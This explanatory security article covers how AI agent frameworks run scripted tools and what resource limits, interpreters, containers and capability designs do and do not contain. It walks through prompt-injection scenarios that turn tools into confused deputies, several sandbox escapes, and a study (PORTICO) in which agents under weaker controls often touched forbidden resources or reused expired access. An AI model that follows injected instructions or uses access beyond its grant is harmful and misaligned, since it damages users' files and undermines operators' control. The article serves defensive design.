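# Scripts run inside AI agent tool frameworks: what resource limits guarantee and what they do not

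## What is a scripted tool, and where does its code run?

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model act on the world. The model can only produce text, so the program offers it a set of tools, which are functions for jobs such as searching the web or writing a file, and runs the ones the model selects. Many of these programs let people add their own tools by writing short scripts, called scripted tools. Once a person has written or installed a scripted tool, the program runs it whenever the model calls it.

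Some programs run the script in their own process, alongside their passwords and data, and put a time limit on each call. Whether to call such a script "sandboxed" depends on what it can access, what the limit restricts, and who wrote the code.

### The agent loop and the host process

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and writes out the loop as an algorithm. The program waits for an event, such as a user message or a scheduled trigger. It assembles a prompt from that event, the earlier conversation, any stored memory and the descriptions of the available tools, and sends the prompt to the model. If the model's output contains a tool call, which is structured text with a tool's name and arguments, the program runs the tool, appends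 the result to the list of messages and sends the list back to the model. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or when the program reaches a maximum number of steps.

The program that runs this loop is the agent framework, or host. It runs as an operating system process, which has its own region of memory and acts under a user's account. The host process tends to hold the most valuable things in the system. In the agent OpenClaw, for instance, a central process named the Gateway holds the configuration, credentials and connections to messaging services, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*.

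Projects differ in who writes the code and in what runs it. Five of them span the range:

- GitHub's *MCP Scripts* lets the author of an automated GitHub workflow define tools inside the workflow file, in JavaScript, shell, Python or Go.
- OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own machines and extend with third-party plugins; Pirch and colleagues date its release to November 2025.
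- smolagents, a Python library from Hugging Face, builds agents that act by writing Python code, which the library then runs.
- Monty, which Pydantic's *Monty* describes as a minimal Python sandbox, is an interpreter (a program that reads code and carries it out) for code that a model wrote.
- Bashkit is an interpreter for shell scripts that runs inside the host process and works on a simulated file system.

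### One call from request to result

GitHub's documentation includes a tool that computes statistics about a text. A ten-line tool of the same kind, in the same format, looks like this:

```yaml
mcp-scripts:
  count-words:
    description: "Count the words in a text"
    inputs:
      text: { type: string, required: true }
    script: |
      const words = text.trim().split(/\s+/);
      const letters = words.join("").length;
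      return { words: words.length,
               mean_length: letters / words.length };
```

The last four lines are the script. The lines above give the tool a name, a description for the model to read, and one required input.

Suppose the user asks for the average word length of "the cat sat". The tool's name and description are already in the prompt, and the model's output names `count-words` and sets `text` to "the cat sat". The framework sends this to a small server that GitHub starts for the purpose, as a request in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common convention for connecting agents to tools. GitHub's draft *MCP Scripts Specification* describes the next steps. The server checks the request's format and the key sent with it, then compares the arguments with the declared inputs. A call without `text` fails at this step with an error code. The server passes a valid call to the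 handler for the script's language. For JavaScript, the handler wraps the script in a function, gives that function the inputs and waits for it to return.

The script returns a count of 3 and a mean length of 3. The server puts these numbers in a reply, and the framework appends the reply to the message list, so the model's input includes them when it writes an answer. If the result had exceeded 500 characters, the server would have saved it to a file and sent back the file's location and size.

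The model does not run the script. It supplies a tool name and arguments, and the script runs with whatever access its environment allows. In GitHub's design, the script runs on the machine that runs the workflow, outside the container that confines the agent. JavaScript tools run inside the tool server's process, not the agent's. For shell, Python and Go tools, GitHub's draft specification and user documentation do not quite match. The specification puts these tools in Docker containers, while the documentation describes the isolation as process-level and warns that tools can access the machine's file system. Operators who rely on container isolation should check that their tools run in a container.

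### Who wrote the code

In the simplest case, the person who configures the agent writes the script. It deserves about as much trust as anything else that person runs on the machine, and it can contain mistakes too. According to Docker's *Script Tool*, a person writes a script tool's command in advance and the model fills in only the declared parameters, whereas with a general shell tool the agent writes the whole command.

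A user may also install a script written by a third party. Pirch and colleagues count over a million "skills" in the marketplaces around OpenClaw. A skill is mainly a written description of how to do a task, but it can include programs. They report that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026. Installation alone can run a third party's code, as OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* warns in the case of plugins.

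The third author is the model, which writes code during a task. Usually nobody reads this code before it runs. Developers accept this because one short program can replace a long series of separate tool calls, and Pydantic says that doing so is often faster, cheaper and more reliable.

OpenClaw trusts installed plugins but not code written by the model. *Code Mode* describes a feature in which the model writes small JavaScript programs that search for tools and call them. The maintainers class that code as hostile and run it in a separate interpreter without direct access to files or the network. They class installed plugins as trusted local code and run them in the same process as the Gateway. The policy treats the two differently because the operator chose the plugin, while nobody chose what the model would write. But an operator can choose a plugin without reading its code, so the protection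 against a harmful plugin depends almost entirely on the decision to install it.

Even a script from a trustworthy author can receive hostile arguments. A language model takes in its instructions and its working material as one stream of text, so an attacker can plant instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent later reads. This is called prompt injection. A model that follows the planted instructions may call the script with arguments the attacker chose.

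For this reason nanohub-mcp's *Security and input hardening*, a guide for people who expose scientific software to agents, classes all tool arguments as untrusted, along with files and the results of earlier tools. Earlier results matter because they stay in the prompt. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, successive tools shared one context, so one tool's output could influence the next call. Declaring a tool's inputs can limit what an injected call can pass to it. Docker's example deployment script inserts an environment name into a shell command but allows only two values, "staging" and "production". An injected call could pick the wrong one, which might do harm, but it could not supply any other text. If the argument were free text, the framework or the script's author would have to handle whatever the call supplied.

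### Where the code runs

The most direct way to run a script is on the host's main thread, the sequence of steps in which the host does its own work. The script then runs as a function of the host. Solace's *Configuring Tools*, the manual for a commercial agent platform, says that any in-process tool therefore "has full access to the agent's memory and is not sandboxed".

A worker thread is a second sequence of steps inside the host's process. The host can do other work while the script runs, but the two can still fail together. One build of Monty runs in JavaScript worker threads, and Pydantic's *Security Model* warns that in that build, a JavaScript engine crash or running out of memory can still affect the host.

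An embedded interpreter is a language implementation that the host includes as a library. A script in it can do only what the interpreter implements. Bashkit's developers rewrote 164 shell commands so that a script never starts a real program, and a Monty script can't open a file on the host unless the host's developer provides an operation for it. These restrictions hold against hostile code only if the interpreter has no bugs that let a script bypass them. An embedded interpreter can also run in any of the other places. OpenClaw's Code Mode runs one in a worker thread. Monty's Rust library runs in the calling process, while its Python package starts a separate process for it.

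That separate process is a child process, a program that the host starts and that has its own memory. It exchanges data with the host through explicit channels. It normally inherits the host's user account and environment variables, which are named settings where programs often keep passwords. Pydantic starts Monty's child processes with few or none of these variables, so that passwords kept there never enter the child's memory.

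A container goes further and gives a group of processes a restricted view of the system's files, network and other processes. OpenClaw's default Docker profile has no network and a read-only root file system. Containers on the same machine still share its kernel, the core of the operating system, and GitHub lists kernel interfaces as a possible escape route. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. According to Hugging Face's *Python code executors*, smolagents can send code to a Docker container or to a virtual machine hosted by an outside provider.

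| Place | What the script shares with the host | What is separate |
|---|---|---|
| Main thread | Memory, user account, files, network, environment variables and the thread itself | Nothing |
| Worker thread | The process, with its account, files, network and total memory | The sequence of execution; in JavaScript, ordinary variables too |
| Embedded interpreter in the host process | The process and its memory, plus any functions the host offers | The script's view of files, network and host data, if the interpreter is sound |
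| Child process | The kernel and, by default, the user account, files, network and environment variables | Memory; a crash normally ends only the child |
| Container | The kernel and the hardware, plus any folders or network access the operator grants | Memory, and the view of files, processes and network |
| Virtual machine | The physical hardware and the software that divides it, plus anything the operator grants; on a remote machine, only the latter | Kernel, memory and files |

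The rows are not a strict ranking. A plain child process can delete the user's files because it has ambient authority, the power that code has simply because of where it runs. A script in a sound embedded interpreter has no command to delete them. But a flaw in that interpreter may expose the host's memory, which the child process does not share.

A sandbox may also cover only part of a framework. OpenClaw ships with sandboxing off. When an operator turns it on, commands and file operations run in the sandbox, but the Gateway process stays outside, according to OpenClaw's *What gets sandboxed*. Plugin code runs in the Gateway, so the operator has to run the whole Gateway in a container to put the plugins in one too.

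### Sandboxes, security boundaries and resource limits

People call most of the places in the table "sandboxes". NIST's *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, gives several definitions, including one about separating whole operating systems from one another. The definition that fits scripts best is a restricted environment that keeps "potentially malicious software" away from every system resource it isn't authorized to use. Because this definition covers malicious software, an environment that stops accidents but that a determined author could escape does not meet it. MITRE's *MID-014*, from a catalogue of protective measures for embedded devices, likewise recommends sandboxes for untrusted code from users or third parties.

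A security boundary is a separation that someone has committed to defending. Microsoft's criteria for deciding which Windows flaws to fix define it as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust, with the split between the kernel and ordinary programs as the classic example. How maintainers respond when code gets across a separation can indicate whether they consider it a boundary. Pydantic pays bounties for ways out of Monty, so it treats the edge of the interpreter as a boundary. Hugging Face does not treat smolagents' local executor as one. The executor restricts imports and built-in functions and has a default time limit of 30 seconds, but Hugging Face states that it "is not a security sandbox". GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026), an entry in a public advisory database, records a similar position on OpenClaw plugins, which are considered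 trusted code, so a plugin that runs system commands has not crossed a boundary.

A resource limit is a cap on a quantity, such as time, memory or the number of calls. OpenClaw's Code Mode allows a program ten seconds and 64 mebibytes of memory by default. Bashkit also counts steps, and stops a script after 10,000 commands or 100,000 loop iterations. Sandboxes need these limits because code with no access to anything outside the sandbox can still loop forever. Resource limits can't replace a sandbox, however, because they don't control which actions a script takes.

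People usually sort the possible harms by three properties of information security, which US law defines in OpenJurist's *Section 3542 · Definitions* and NIST also uses. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those with a right to it. Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys it. Availability means that people can get it reliably and in time.

If the text passed to `count-words` is an unsigned contract, a malicious version of the script could send the contract to an outside server, which breaches confidentiality, or alter the file it came from, which breaches integrity. A version that never returned would freeze the agent, which breaches availability. A time limit addresses the freeze if the host can stop the script when the time is up. It prevents the other two harms only if they take longer than the limit.

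## What can a script inside the host process reach?

A script that the host runs as an ordinary function can reach nearly everything the host can. For example, if a personal agent runs `count-words` on its main thread and someone has replaced the script's four lines with malicious ones, those lines have nearly all of the agent's access.

### Ambient authority

When the script opens a file, the operating system checks which user account the process runs under, not which function inside the process made the request. The script can therefore read, change or delete any file the user could, including private keys, browser data and the agent's own settings. Its network connections come from the user's machine, so it can also contact devices on a home or office network that outsiders can't reach.

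A script inside the host process can read all of the process's environment variables, including every password the operator put there, whichever tool it was meant for. The script also shares the host's memory, which holds other credentials that the host loaded from files or received when a user logged in. A programming language may hide some variables from ordinary code, but this is mostly meant to keep code organized, and language runtimes tend to include debugging features that get around it.

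The other tools are in the same memory too. Most scripting languages let code replace a shared function while the program is running. If `count-words` replaced the function that other tools use for web requests, it could read every key they sent and alter every reply they received, while the operator saw a normal word count. The replacement would stay in place after `count-words` returned, until the host restarted. Files the script wrote and programs it started could remain even after the restart.

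All of this is ambient authority, which the script has without anyone granting it. The script can use it without exploiting a bug. *Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper on access control by Miller and Shapiro, uses the card game Solitaire as an example. The game needs to draw in its window, receive mouse clicks and perhaps save a file. On an ordinary computer it can also search the user's email and sell what it finds, "all the while playing only within the rules of your system".

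Moving the script into a child process protects the host's memory and the other tools' code, but the script can still reach most other things it could reach from inside the host process. The payments company Block (2026) runs some script tools this way and intends them to have that access. It offers the child process for jobs that its more restricted interpreter can't do, and it treats the scripts as trusted code that the user chose to deploy.

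### Least privilege and complete mediation

Ambient authority conflicts with two of the oldest principles in computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) collected design principles for systems that many people share. One of them, the principle of least privilege, is that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog, *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege*, 2005). This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer privileged programs that can interfere with one another. An earlier paper, *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics* (Saltzer, 1973), credits the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency.

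Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object against the rules. Checking only when the program starts is not enough, nor is checking only the usual route if another route exists.

Under least privilege, `count-words` could only receive one piece of text and return two numbers. Running it in the host process gives it access to everything the user's account can reach. Mediation fails too, because the framework may check that the model is allowed to call `count-words`, but the script's file and network operations go straight to the operating system, which checks only the permissions of the host's account.

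### Permission and authority

Miller (2006) separates two meanings of "privilege" in *Robust Composition*, a doctoral thesis on combining programs that don't trust each other. A program's permissions are the actions it may perform on things it can access directly. Its authority is every effect it can cause, directly or through other programs it may talk to. Miller finds it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege means least permission or least authority, and considers the difference enormous.

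In Miller's example, Alice has permission to write to a file that lists a computer's user accounts. Bob doesn't, but he can send messages to Alice, who writes whatever he asks. Bob therefore has the authority to write to the file through Alice, even without permission to write to it himself. Similarly, if a confined script can't open any file but can call a host function `save_note(name, text)`, its authority includes every file that `save_note` will write on request.

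Miller sets out how the quantities relate. Let CP be the accesses a system's permissions allow at present, EP the permissions its programs will eventually obtain, and EA the authority they will eventually have. Permissions can grow as programs pass access to one another, and authority includes indirect effects, so

CP ⊆ EP ⊆ EA.

CP is easy to look up, but it is not safe to rely on, because it leaves out everything a program could do through others. EA is the set that matters, and nobody can calculate it in general, since it depends on how every program will behave. Miller's solution is to calculate something larger. TA is the authority that would result if every program did everything its permissions allowed. BA is a tighter estimate that takes into account what some of the programs actually do. These satisfy

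EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA,

so if a harmful access is missing from BA or TA, it is missing from EA as well.

Suppose `save_note` runs in the host and could technically write anywhere on the disk, so TA for the script includes the whole disk. If a reviewer reads the function's code and confirms that it can only create files in one notes folder, BA shrinks to that folder, whatever the script's code does. A developer can therefore limit a script nobody has read by reviewing the host functions it may call, which are usually fewer than the scripts and change less often.

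The bounds cover only what programs do through the system's official channels, so Miller leaves out leaks through timing and similar side effects. Miller defined the terms informally in the thesis. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016), which Miller co-wrote, proposed formal definitions for a small programming language.

### Object capabilities

One way to keep a program's authority small is to let it use only the objects it has been given access to. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object it names. In an object-capability system, an ordinary reference from one object to another serves as the ticket.

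Miller and Shapiro show the difference with two Unix commands that both copy a file:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

In the `cp` line, the shell passes two file names to `cp`, which has to open the files itself. Since the user might name any file, `cp` needs access to all of them. In the `cat` line, the shell opens the two files and passes `cat` the open connections. On a normal system, `cat` still runs with the user's full authority, but it could do its job with access to only those two connections.

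In a language built on this idea, code has a reference only if it starts with one, creates the object itself, or receives the reference from code that already has it. Two unconnected groups of objects can therefore never become connected. This holds only if the language prevents code from forging references, reading another object's private data, or using global variables that any code can change. Java doesn't meet these conditions because it has global variables that code can change. Ordinary JavaScript and Python fail for similar reasons, so a host can't confine an in-process script just by limiting the arguments it passes, because the script can get other references from its environment.

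Someone who grants a capability can revoke it later if they grant it through a forwarding object. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses this design to answer a common objection, that capabilities could not be revoked. Alice gives Bob a reference to a forwarder, which passes his messages on to Carol. To end his access, Alice tells the forwarder to stop. Bob keeps his reference, but his messages no longer reach Carol.

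### The confused deputy

A script can also cause harm when its author is honest. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the systems designer Norm Hardy described a compiler at a company that sold time on shared computers. The company kept the compiler in a system directory and let it write files there so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost.

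Every component had followed its rules. The compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, but no way to specify which one applied to a given file. Hardy rejected the idea of having the compiler check file names because the list of sensitive files would keep changing and some people had legitimate reasons to write to that directory. The company then added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. With capabilities, the user would pass the compiler access to the output file itself, so a user without access to the billing file could not pass that access to the compiler.

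A scripted tool can easily end up in the same position as the compiler. Suppose a tool called `export-summary` writes a summary to whatever path it receives. Because it runs in the host process, it can also write to the agent's settings file. A user asks the agent to summarize a web page, and instructions hidden in the page lead the model to pass the path of that file to the tool. The script then overwrites the settings, so the page's author has used the tool's access to change a file on a computer they had no access to themselves.

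If the user picked the destination in a dialog, and the host passed the script only that open file, the path in the web page would have no effect. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article by the security company Semgrep, recommends capabilities to agent developers for this reason. Capabilities solve less of the problem when the model chooses the file. A model that has access to both a draft and a signed contract can be persuaded to overwrite the contract, and its capability for the contract will be valid.

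### One tool in JavaScript and in Python

GitHub's draft specification for MCP Scripts applies least privilege much more strictly to shell, Python and Go tools than to JavaScript tools. The containers for shell, Python and Go tools hold only the environment variables that the workflow's author declares for the tool. By default, they have no access to the workflow's files and can open outbound connections only to domains the author allows. A Go tool can write to a temporary working directory. The server also replaces known secrets in every tool's output before the output reaches the model, but this doesn't affect anything a script has already sent elsewhere.

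JavaScript tools run in the server's process and read their secrets from `process.env`, the standard Node.js object for environment variables. GitHub also gives them seven objects, including a GitHub API client (`github`), file utilities (`io` and `glob`) and an object that runs commands (`exec`).

The same document requires JavaScript tools to have an isolated module scope, limited execution time and no access to the server's internals. It suggests using V8 isolates, which are separate instances of the JavaScript engine with their own memory. A later passage only recommends these measures, and the draft contradicts itself on whether JavaScript tools have a time limit. An appendix says the ready-made objects must be provided "in sandboxed environment".

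These rules are hard to reconcile. An isolate can keep a script away from the server's variables, but a command started through `exec` is a new process outside the isolate. Unless the server sends such commands to a container, they run on the workflow's machine under the server's account. In Miller's terms, the isolate reduces the script's permissions, but `exec` leaves its authority almost as large as before. GitHub also gives scripts the `core` object but forbids them to change the workflow's status through it. The draft describes no mechanism that would stop a hostile author from doing so.

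Suppose a workflow has two tools. `count-words` declares no secrets, and `create-issue`, an example from GitHub's draft, declares a GitHub access token. The table shows what a malicious `count-words` could reach in each version.

| Target | JavaScript, in the server's process | JavaScript, in an isolate but with the ready-made objects | Python, in a container as the draft requires |
|---|---|---|---|
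| The token for `create-issue` | Yes, if the server keeps both tools' variables in its own environment | Not directly | No |
| Files on the workflow's machine | Any that the server's account can open | The same, through `io`, unless the server restricts it | None of the workflow's files by default |
| Commands | Any that the server's account can run | The same, through `exec`, unless the server restricts it | Only inside the container |
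| Network | Whatever the machine can reach | What the workflow permits, though `exec` may bypass this | Only domains the workflow allows |
| The server's memory and other tools' code | Yes | Not directly | No |

The draft's guarantee is hardest to meet for the token. GitHub requires that each tool have access only to its own declared variables, but in Node.js all code in a process normally shares one `process.env`. A server that runs two JavaScript tools in the same process therefore needs another mechanism to keep their secrets separate. GitHub lists one tool trying to read another's environment or temporary files as a threat.

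`count-words` doesn't need this access, so the containerized Python version is the better choice. The choice is harder for `create-issue`, because the `github` object is convenient and the tool needs the token either way. The author could still run it in a container, declare only that token and allow only that one domain. The last column applies only if the deployed version uses containers, which GitHub's user documentation leaves in doubt.

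### Authority that comes with a grant

A sound interpreter or container removes ambient authority, so the script can reach only what the developer gives it, which can still be a great deal.

Developers who use smolagents' local executor can add to the list of libraries that a program may import. Many agents need to fetch web pages, so a developer might add the popular Python library `requests`. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) recorded the result as a flaw in February 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-2654 Detail* (2026) classes it as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests on the attacker's behalf. The entry names smolagents version 1.24.0 and says that a working exploit is public and that the vendor did not respond to the report. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2654* (2026), last updated in May, repeats that statement.

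The security company Miggo attributes the problem to the design of the executor rather than to a faulty line of code. Once the developer has allowed the `requests` library, nothing checks which addresses the program contacts. Its traffic comes from the server, so it can reach internal services that are closed to the public internet. On a cloud machine, it may also reach the provider's metadata service, which can issue temporary credentials for the cloud account. Another security company, SentinelOne, describes the server as a confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its own privileges on someone else's behalf.

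Assessments of the severity vary widely. The NVD page shows a score of 5.3 out of 10, "medium", from VulDB, the organization that assigned the identifier. Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-2654* (2026) lists a later score of 9.8, "critical", from NVD itself. VulDB and NVD used different versions of the scoring system. VulDB also assumed that the attacker already has some access and can do limited damage, while NVD assumed no prior access and severe damage. The real severity depends on the deployment. The exposure may be slight on a laptop with nothing else on its network, but it could be serious on a cloud server with broad credentials.

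Whether this is a flaw in smolagents is debatable. Hugging Face says that the local executor is not a security sandbox, and the developer chose to allow `requests`. But someone who allows `requests` probably has public websites in mind, and the library lets a script contact any address the server can reach. A host function that fetched pages only from listed domains, and checked every request and redirect, would be much closer to what the developer meant.

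In OpenClaw's Code Mode, an operator can run the model's programs in a confined interpreter called QuickJS. But OpenClaw's *Code Mode internals* states that "granting a powerful tool still grants its capabilities to a QuickJS guest". For example, if the operator makes a shell tool available, a program that can't start a process itself can use the shell tool to start one.

OpenClaw sends each of these calls back through the host, which applies the same sandbox policy, approval rules and checks as it would to a direct call from the model. This helps if the policy is narrow. If the policy lets the shell tool run any command without asking, the host won't block any shell command the script sends. The isolation also depends on the operator choosing QuickJS. By default, Code Mode uses a Node.js feature that OpenClaw says is not a security boundary, and a program that escapes it can avoid the tool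 checks altogether.

Some frameworks give scripts broad access from the start. EPAM's *JavaScript Agents Development Guide* describes scripts that run in an embedded interpreter and can call more than 67 tools as ordinary functions. The guide's example script reads a ticket in the project tracker Jira, changes its labels and posts a comment. A script with these functions could alter a company's project records without accessing any files.

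Functions granted to a script can also be dangerous in combination. A script that can both read documents and fetch web pages can leak every document it can read, while a script with only one of these functions has either no way to send documents or nothing confidential to send. A developer who approves tools one at a time may miss this, because neither tool looks dangerous alone.

### Authority that outlasts its purpose

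Most frameworks grant access for a whole task or session, even if the agent needs it for only a few minutes. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses its title for access that remains after its purpose has ended, and presents PORTICO to remove it. PORTICO is a reference monitor, a component that checks every tool call before it takes effect.

Someone first writes a contract for the task, listing what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, which events end a temporary grant, and what it may never do. In the paper's main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to a program. It starts with access to one source file, the matching test file and the test command. When it needs a second source file, it requests access. If the contract has a rule for that file, PORTICO issues a handle tied to the task, the file, the type of access and the current grant. The agent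 must present the handle to read or edit the file. When the tests pass, PORTICO removes the handle from the options the model sees and rejects it if the model tries to use it again.

Only a trusted event can end a grant, such as a test run that PORTICO started or a person's approval. A statement by the model that it has finished doesn't count. After revocation, the file's name and contents may still be in the conversation, but the model can't open the file again without a new grant.

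Santos-Grueiro tested PORTICO mainly with Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open-weight coding model. To isolate the effect of revocation, he compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same times but never withdrew them. Both versions completed all ten runs and stayed within scope until the grants were due to end. The model then tried to reread a file, which PORTICO blocked in all ten runs and the version without revocation allowed in all ten. In six scripted cases where an old handle was used for a forbidden write, PORTICO blocked every write and the other version carried out every one. Six more cases with a live model, covering file writes, changes to a code repository and network connections, had the same results.

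These perfect scores follow almost directly from the design, because one version deletes the handle and the other keeps it. They confirm that the mechanism works, and Santos-Grueiro describes the scripted write test in similar terms. The scores don't measure how often a real agent would misuse old access.

A broader test placed tempting but forbidden resources within the agent's reach in 17 scenarios, each run five times. With full access, the agent broke the contract in every run. It did so in 82% of runs with a fixed list of allowed tools, in 86% with an ordinary sandbox, and in none of the 85 runs with PORTICO. However, the test used the same contract to enforce the rules and to score the results. It therefore shows that PORTICO enforced its contract but not that the contract was a good one, since a contract that grants too much would also produce no violations.

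On ordinary coding tasks that sometimes needed extra files, the agent completed fewer runs with PORTICO (161 of 185) than with the fixed list (180). When PORTICO allowed no additional grants, the success rate fell to 21%, so the agent's success depended mostly on being able to request more. In a supplementary set of 42 runs on real software projects, the agent completed 31 with PORTICO and all 42 with the version without revocation. Some contracts had ended a grant too early or offered no way to renew it. The study did not measure how long contracts take to write.

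PORTICO's guarantees cover only calls that pass through it. A coding agent's calls can all pass through it if tools are the model's only way to act, but a script inside the host process can bypass it. Even after PORTICO withdraws the handle for a file, the script could still open the file directly, and the operating system would check only the account's permissions.

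## Can an in-process interpreter be treated as a sandbox?

Checking every tool call doesn't help if a script can open files without making one. An interpreter inside the host process can remove that direct access, and agent frameworks do this in two ways. Some run the script in a full programming language, usually the one the host runs in, and filter out the dangerous parts. Others run it in a separate interpreter that has no access to the host until a developer grants it.

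Filtering does not produce a sandbox, and the makers of smolagents and Node.js both warn against treating their filtered environments as one. A separate interpreter can be a sandbox, because its developers can realistically commit to containing hostile scripts. But if it shares the host's process, a single memory bug can give a script access to everything the host can access.

### One line of code in each design

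Suppose a malicious version of `count-words`, written in Python, contains this line:

```python
keys = open("/home/user/private-keys.txt").read()
```

In a full Python installation, the `open` function can read any file the user can read. A filter can easily block direct calls to `open` by allowing only names on a list. But Python objects hold references to other objects, and a chain of references can lead from a harmless object to one that opens files or starts programs. The filter has to block every such chain, including those that pass through any library the developer allows.

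A separate interpreter such as Monty has no code for opening files. When a script asks for one, Monty and the host go through three steps:

1. Monty pauses the script and sends the host a description of the request, which names the operation and the path.
2. The host checks whether the developer has made that path available to the script.
3. If so, the host reads the file and returns its contents, and the script continues. If not, the script gets an error.

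According to Pydantic, Monty has no need to block file access because the capability "does not exist in the bytecode VM", the part of Monty that carries out instructions.

A filter fails when it leaves a path unblocked, and each new language feature or permitted library can add such a path. A separate interpreter fails when a script can exploit a bug in its implementation. Even without such a bug, a script can do harm if the developer gives the interpreter a function that allows too much.

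### Filtered Python in smolagents

In early 2025, Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* described the local executor in smolagents as a "more secure" replacement for the ordinary Python interpreter. The executor turns a program into a syntax tree, which is a structured list of its operations, and carries them out one at a time under four rules:

- It refuses imports unless the developer has listed the library.
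- It also refuses parts of a permitted library that match a list of dangerous patterns. The standard text-matching library `re`, for example, could otherwise lead to the library that starts other programs.
- It counts elementary operations and stops the program when the count reaches a cap.
- It raises an error for any operation that its authors did not define.

This resembles a separate interpreter, but the program's values are ordinary Python objects in the host's memory, and the permitted libraries are the host's own copies. A harmless library can therefore link to a dangerous one, which is why the second rule exists. In Monty, a library has no such links unless the developer creates them.

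Hugging Face called the executor "certainly not watertight, as no local python sandbox can really be", and gave the example of a program that uses a permitted image library to save thousands of pictures until the disk is full. It said it had never seen the executor cause damage. It believed an attack would require a model that someone had tampered with, which it considered unlikely for well-known models from trusted providers.

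That last argument underestimated the risk because it left out prompt injection, which can influence the code that a perfectly ordinary model writes.

In July 2025, NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* recorded an escape from the executor in smolagents version 1.14.0. The executor checked code before and during execution, but attackers could use permitted modules and functions to run arbitrary code on the host. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 1.17.0. In September, CVE-2025-9959 recorded another escape, caused by incomplete checks on Python's special attributes. Filters are prone to flaws like these, in which the rules work as written but miss a way to escape.

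The July record describes the executor as a "core security boundary intended to isolate untrusted code". Hugging Face had not promised that much, although it did treat the escape as a vulnerability and fix it. In its documentation for version 1.26.0, released in 2026, Hugging Face says that the executor is not a security sandbox and tells developers to use a remote executor for untrusted code.

The advice has hardly changed. The 2025 guide already said that the only secure way to run model-written code was to isolate it from the local environment. But the newer wording is harder to misread, because the 2025 guide also called the executor "more secure", which a developer in a hurry could easily have read as "secure enough".

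The executor is still useful against mistakes. If a model writes a program that needlessly imports a file-deletion library, the executor blocks the import. It is much less useful against someone trying to escape, because they need to find only one path that the developers missed.

### Filtered JavaScript in Node.js

Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, includes a module called `vm` that runs code in a new context, which is a fresh set of global variables. Code in the new context can't refer to the host's variables by name, but it isn't fully isolated. It runs on the same JavaScript engine and in the same memory as the host, and any object that the host passes in may still link back to the host's side.

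The Node.js documentation warns that the `vm` module is not a security mechanism and that developers should not run untrusted code with it. OpenClaw uses the module in one of its two Code Mode executors. It adds guards meant to limit which global variables and modules a program can access, but gives users a similar warning.

Filters have also failed at large companies with strong security teams. PentesterLab (2026) summarizes a case at Google, which ran scripts in the JavaScript engine Rhino and used its own permission checker to limit what they could reach. A researcher got past the checker and escaped completely into Borg, the system that manages Google's data centers.

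### Older sandboxes that their makers withdrew

Long before there were AI agents, Python had two modules for sandboxing code inside the interpreter. `rexec` ran code with restricted versions of the built-in functions and the import mechanism. `Bastion` wrapped an object so that untrusted code could call only some of its methods. Python's developers disabled both in version 2.3, released in 2003, and later removed them. A redesign of Python's classes had created new ways to escape the restrictions, and nobody had the time or interest to fix them.

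Java's Security Manager lasted much longer. It was best known for confining applets, small programs that web pages could run in visitors' browsers. Before a sensitive operation such as opening a file, Java's libraries checked with the Security Manager that the code behind the request had permission. Browsers eventually dropped applets, and few developers used the Security Manager on servers. JEP 411, a formal proposal to change Java, deprecated it in 2021, partly because it took so much work to maintain. JEP 486 permanently disabled it in Java 24, released in March 2025.

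Python withdrew its modules because they had known holes, and Java withdrew its filter because it was mostly unused and took a lot of work to maintain. Both needed constant upkeep. A filter covers the whole language, so anyone who adds a feature has to consider whether it gives restricted code a way around the restrictions. A separate interpreter avoids part of this work, because a new feature in standard Python isn't available in Monty until someone implements it there.

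### Interpreters that start without access

By default, a Monty script has access to little beyond the clock and random numbers, and the developer can turn both off. Pydantic treats the clock as a weak form of access because a script can use it to measure how long things take. Monty also cannot call libraries written in C or other compiled languages, which many ordinary Python packages depend on.

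A developer can then add access in three ways. One is a host function, such as one that takes a product code and returns the product's price. The script calls it like any other function. Monty pauses while the function runs in the host with the host's full authority, and the script then receives the result.

Another is to share an object from the host. The script can use only the parts of the object that the developer lists, and the list starts empty. In Pydantic's example, the object is a bank account, and the script can see the owner and balance and call `withdraw`, but it can't call `close`. If a permitted method returns another object from the host, Monty doesn't pass it to the script unless the developer has written a policy for it. This blocks a path that filters tend to miss, where a harmless object leads to a powerful one.

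The third way is to share a folder, which the script sees under a made-up path. The host opens the folder once and carries out every file operation relative to it. A script can't get outside the folder by asking for a parent folder or by swapping a file for a link while the host is reading.

Pydantic guarantees that a script can reach only what the developer provides, but says it "cannot guarantee that what you handed it is safe". For example, a host function that fetches any web address gives a Monty script the same web access that the `requests` library gave programs in smolagents.

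OpenClaw's stricter executor runs scripts in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine written in C, a language in which memory bugs are common. OpenClaw uses a version compiled to WebAssembly, an instruction format in which a program can access only its own block of memory and the functions it was given. A memory bug in QuickJS can therefore corrupt that block but not the host's memory. An attacker would need a second flaw, in the WebAssembly implementation, to get further.

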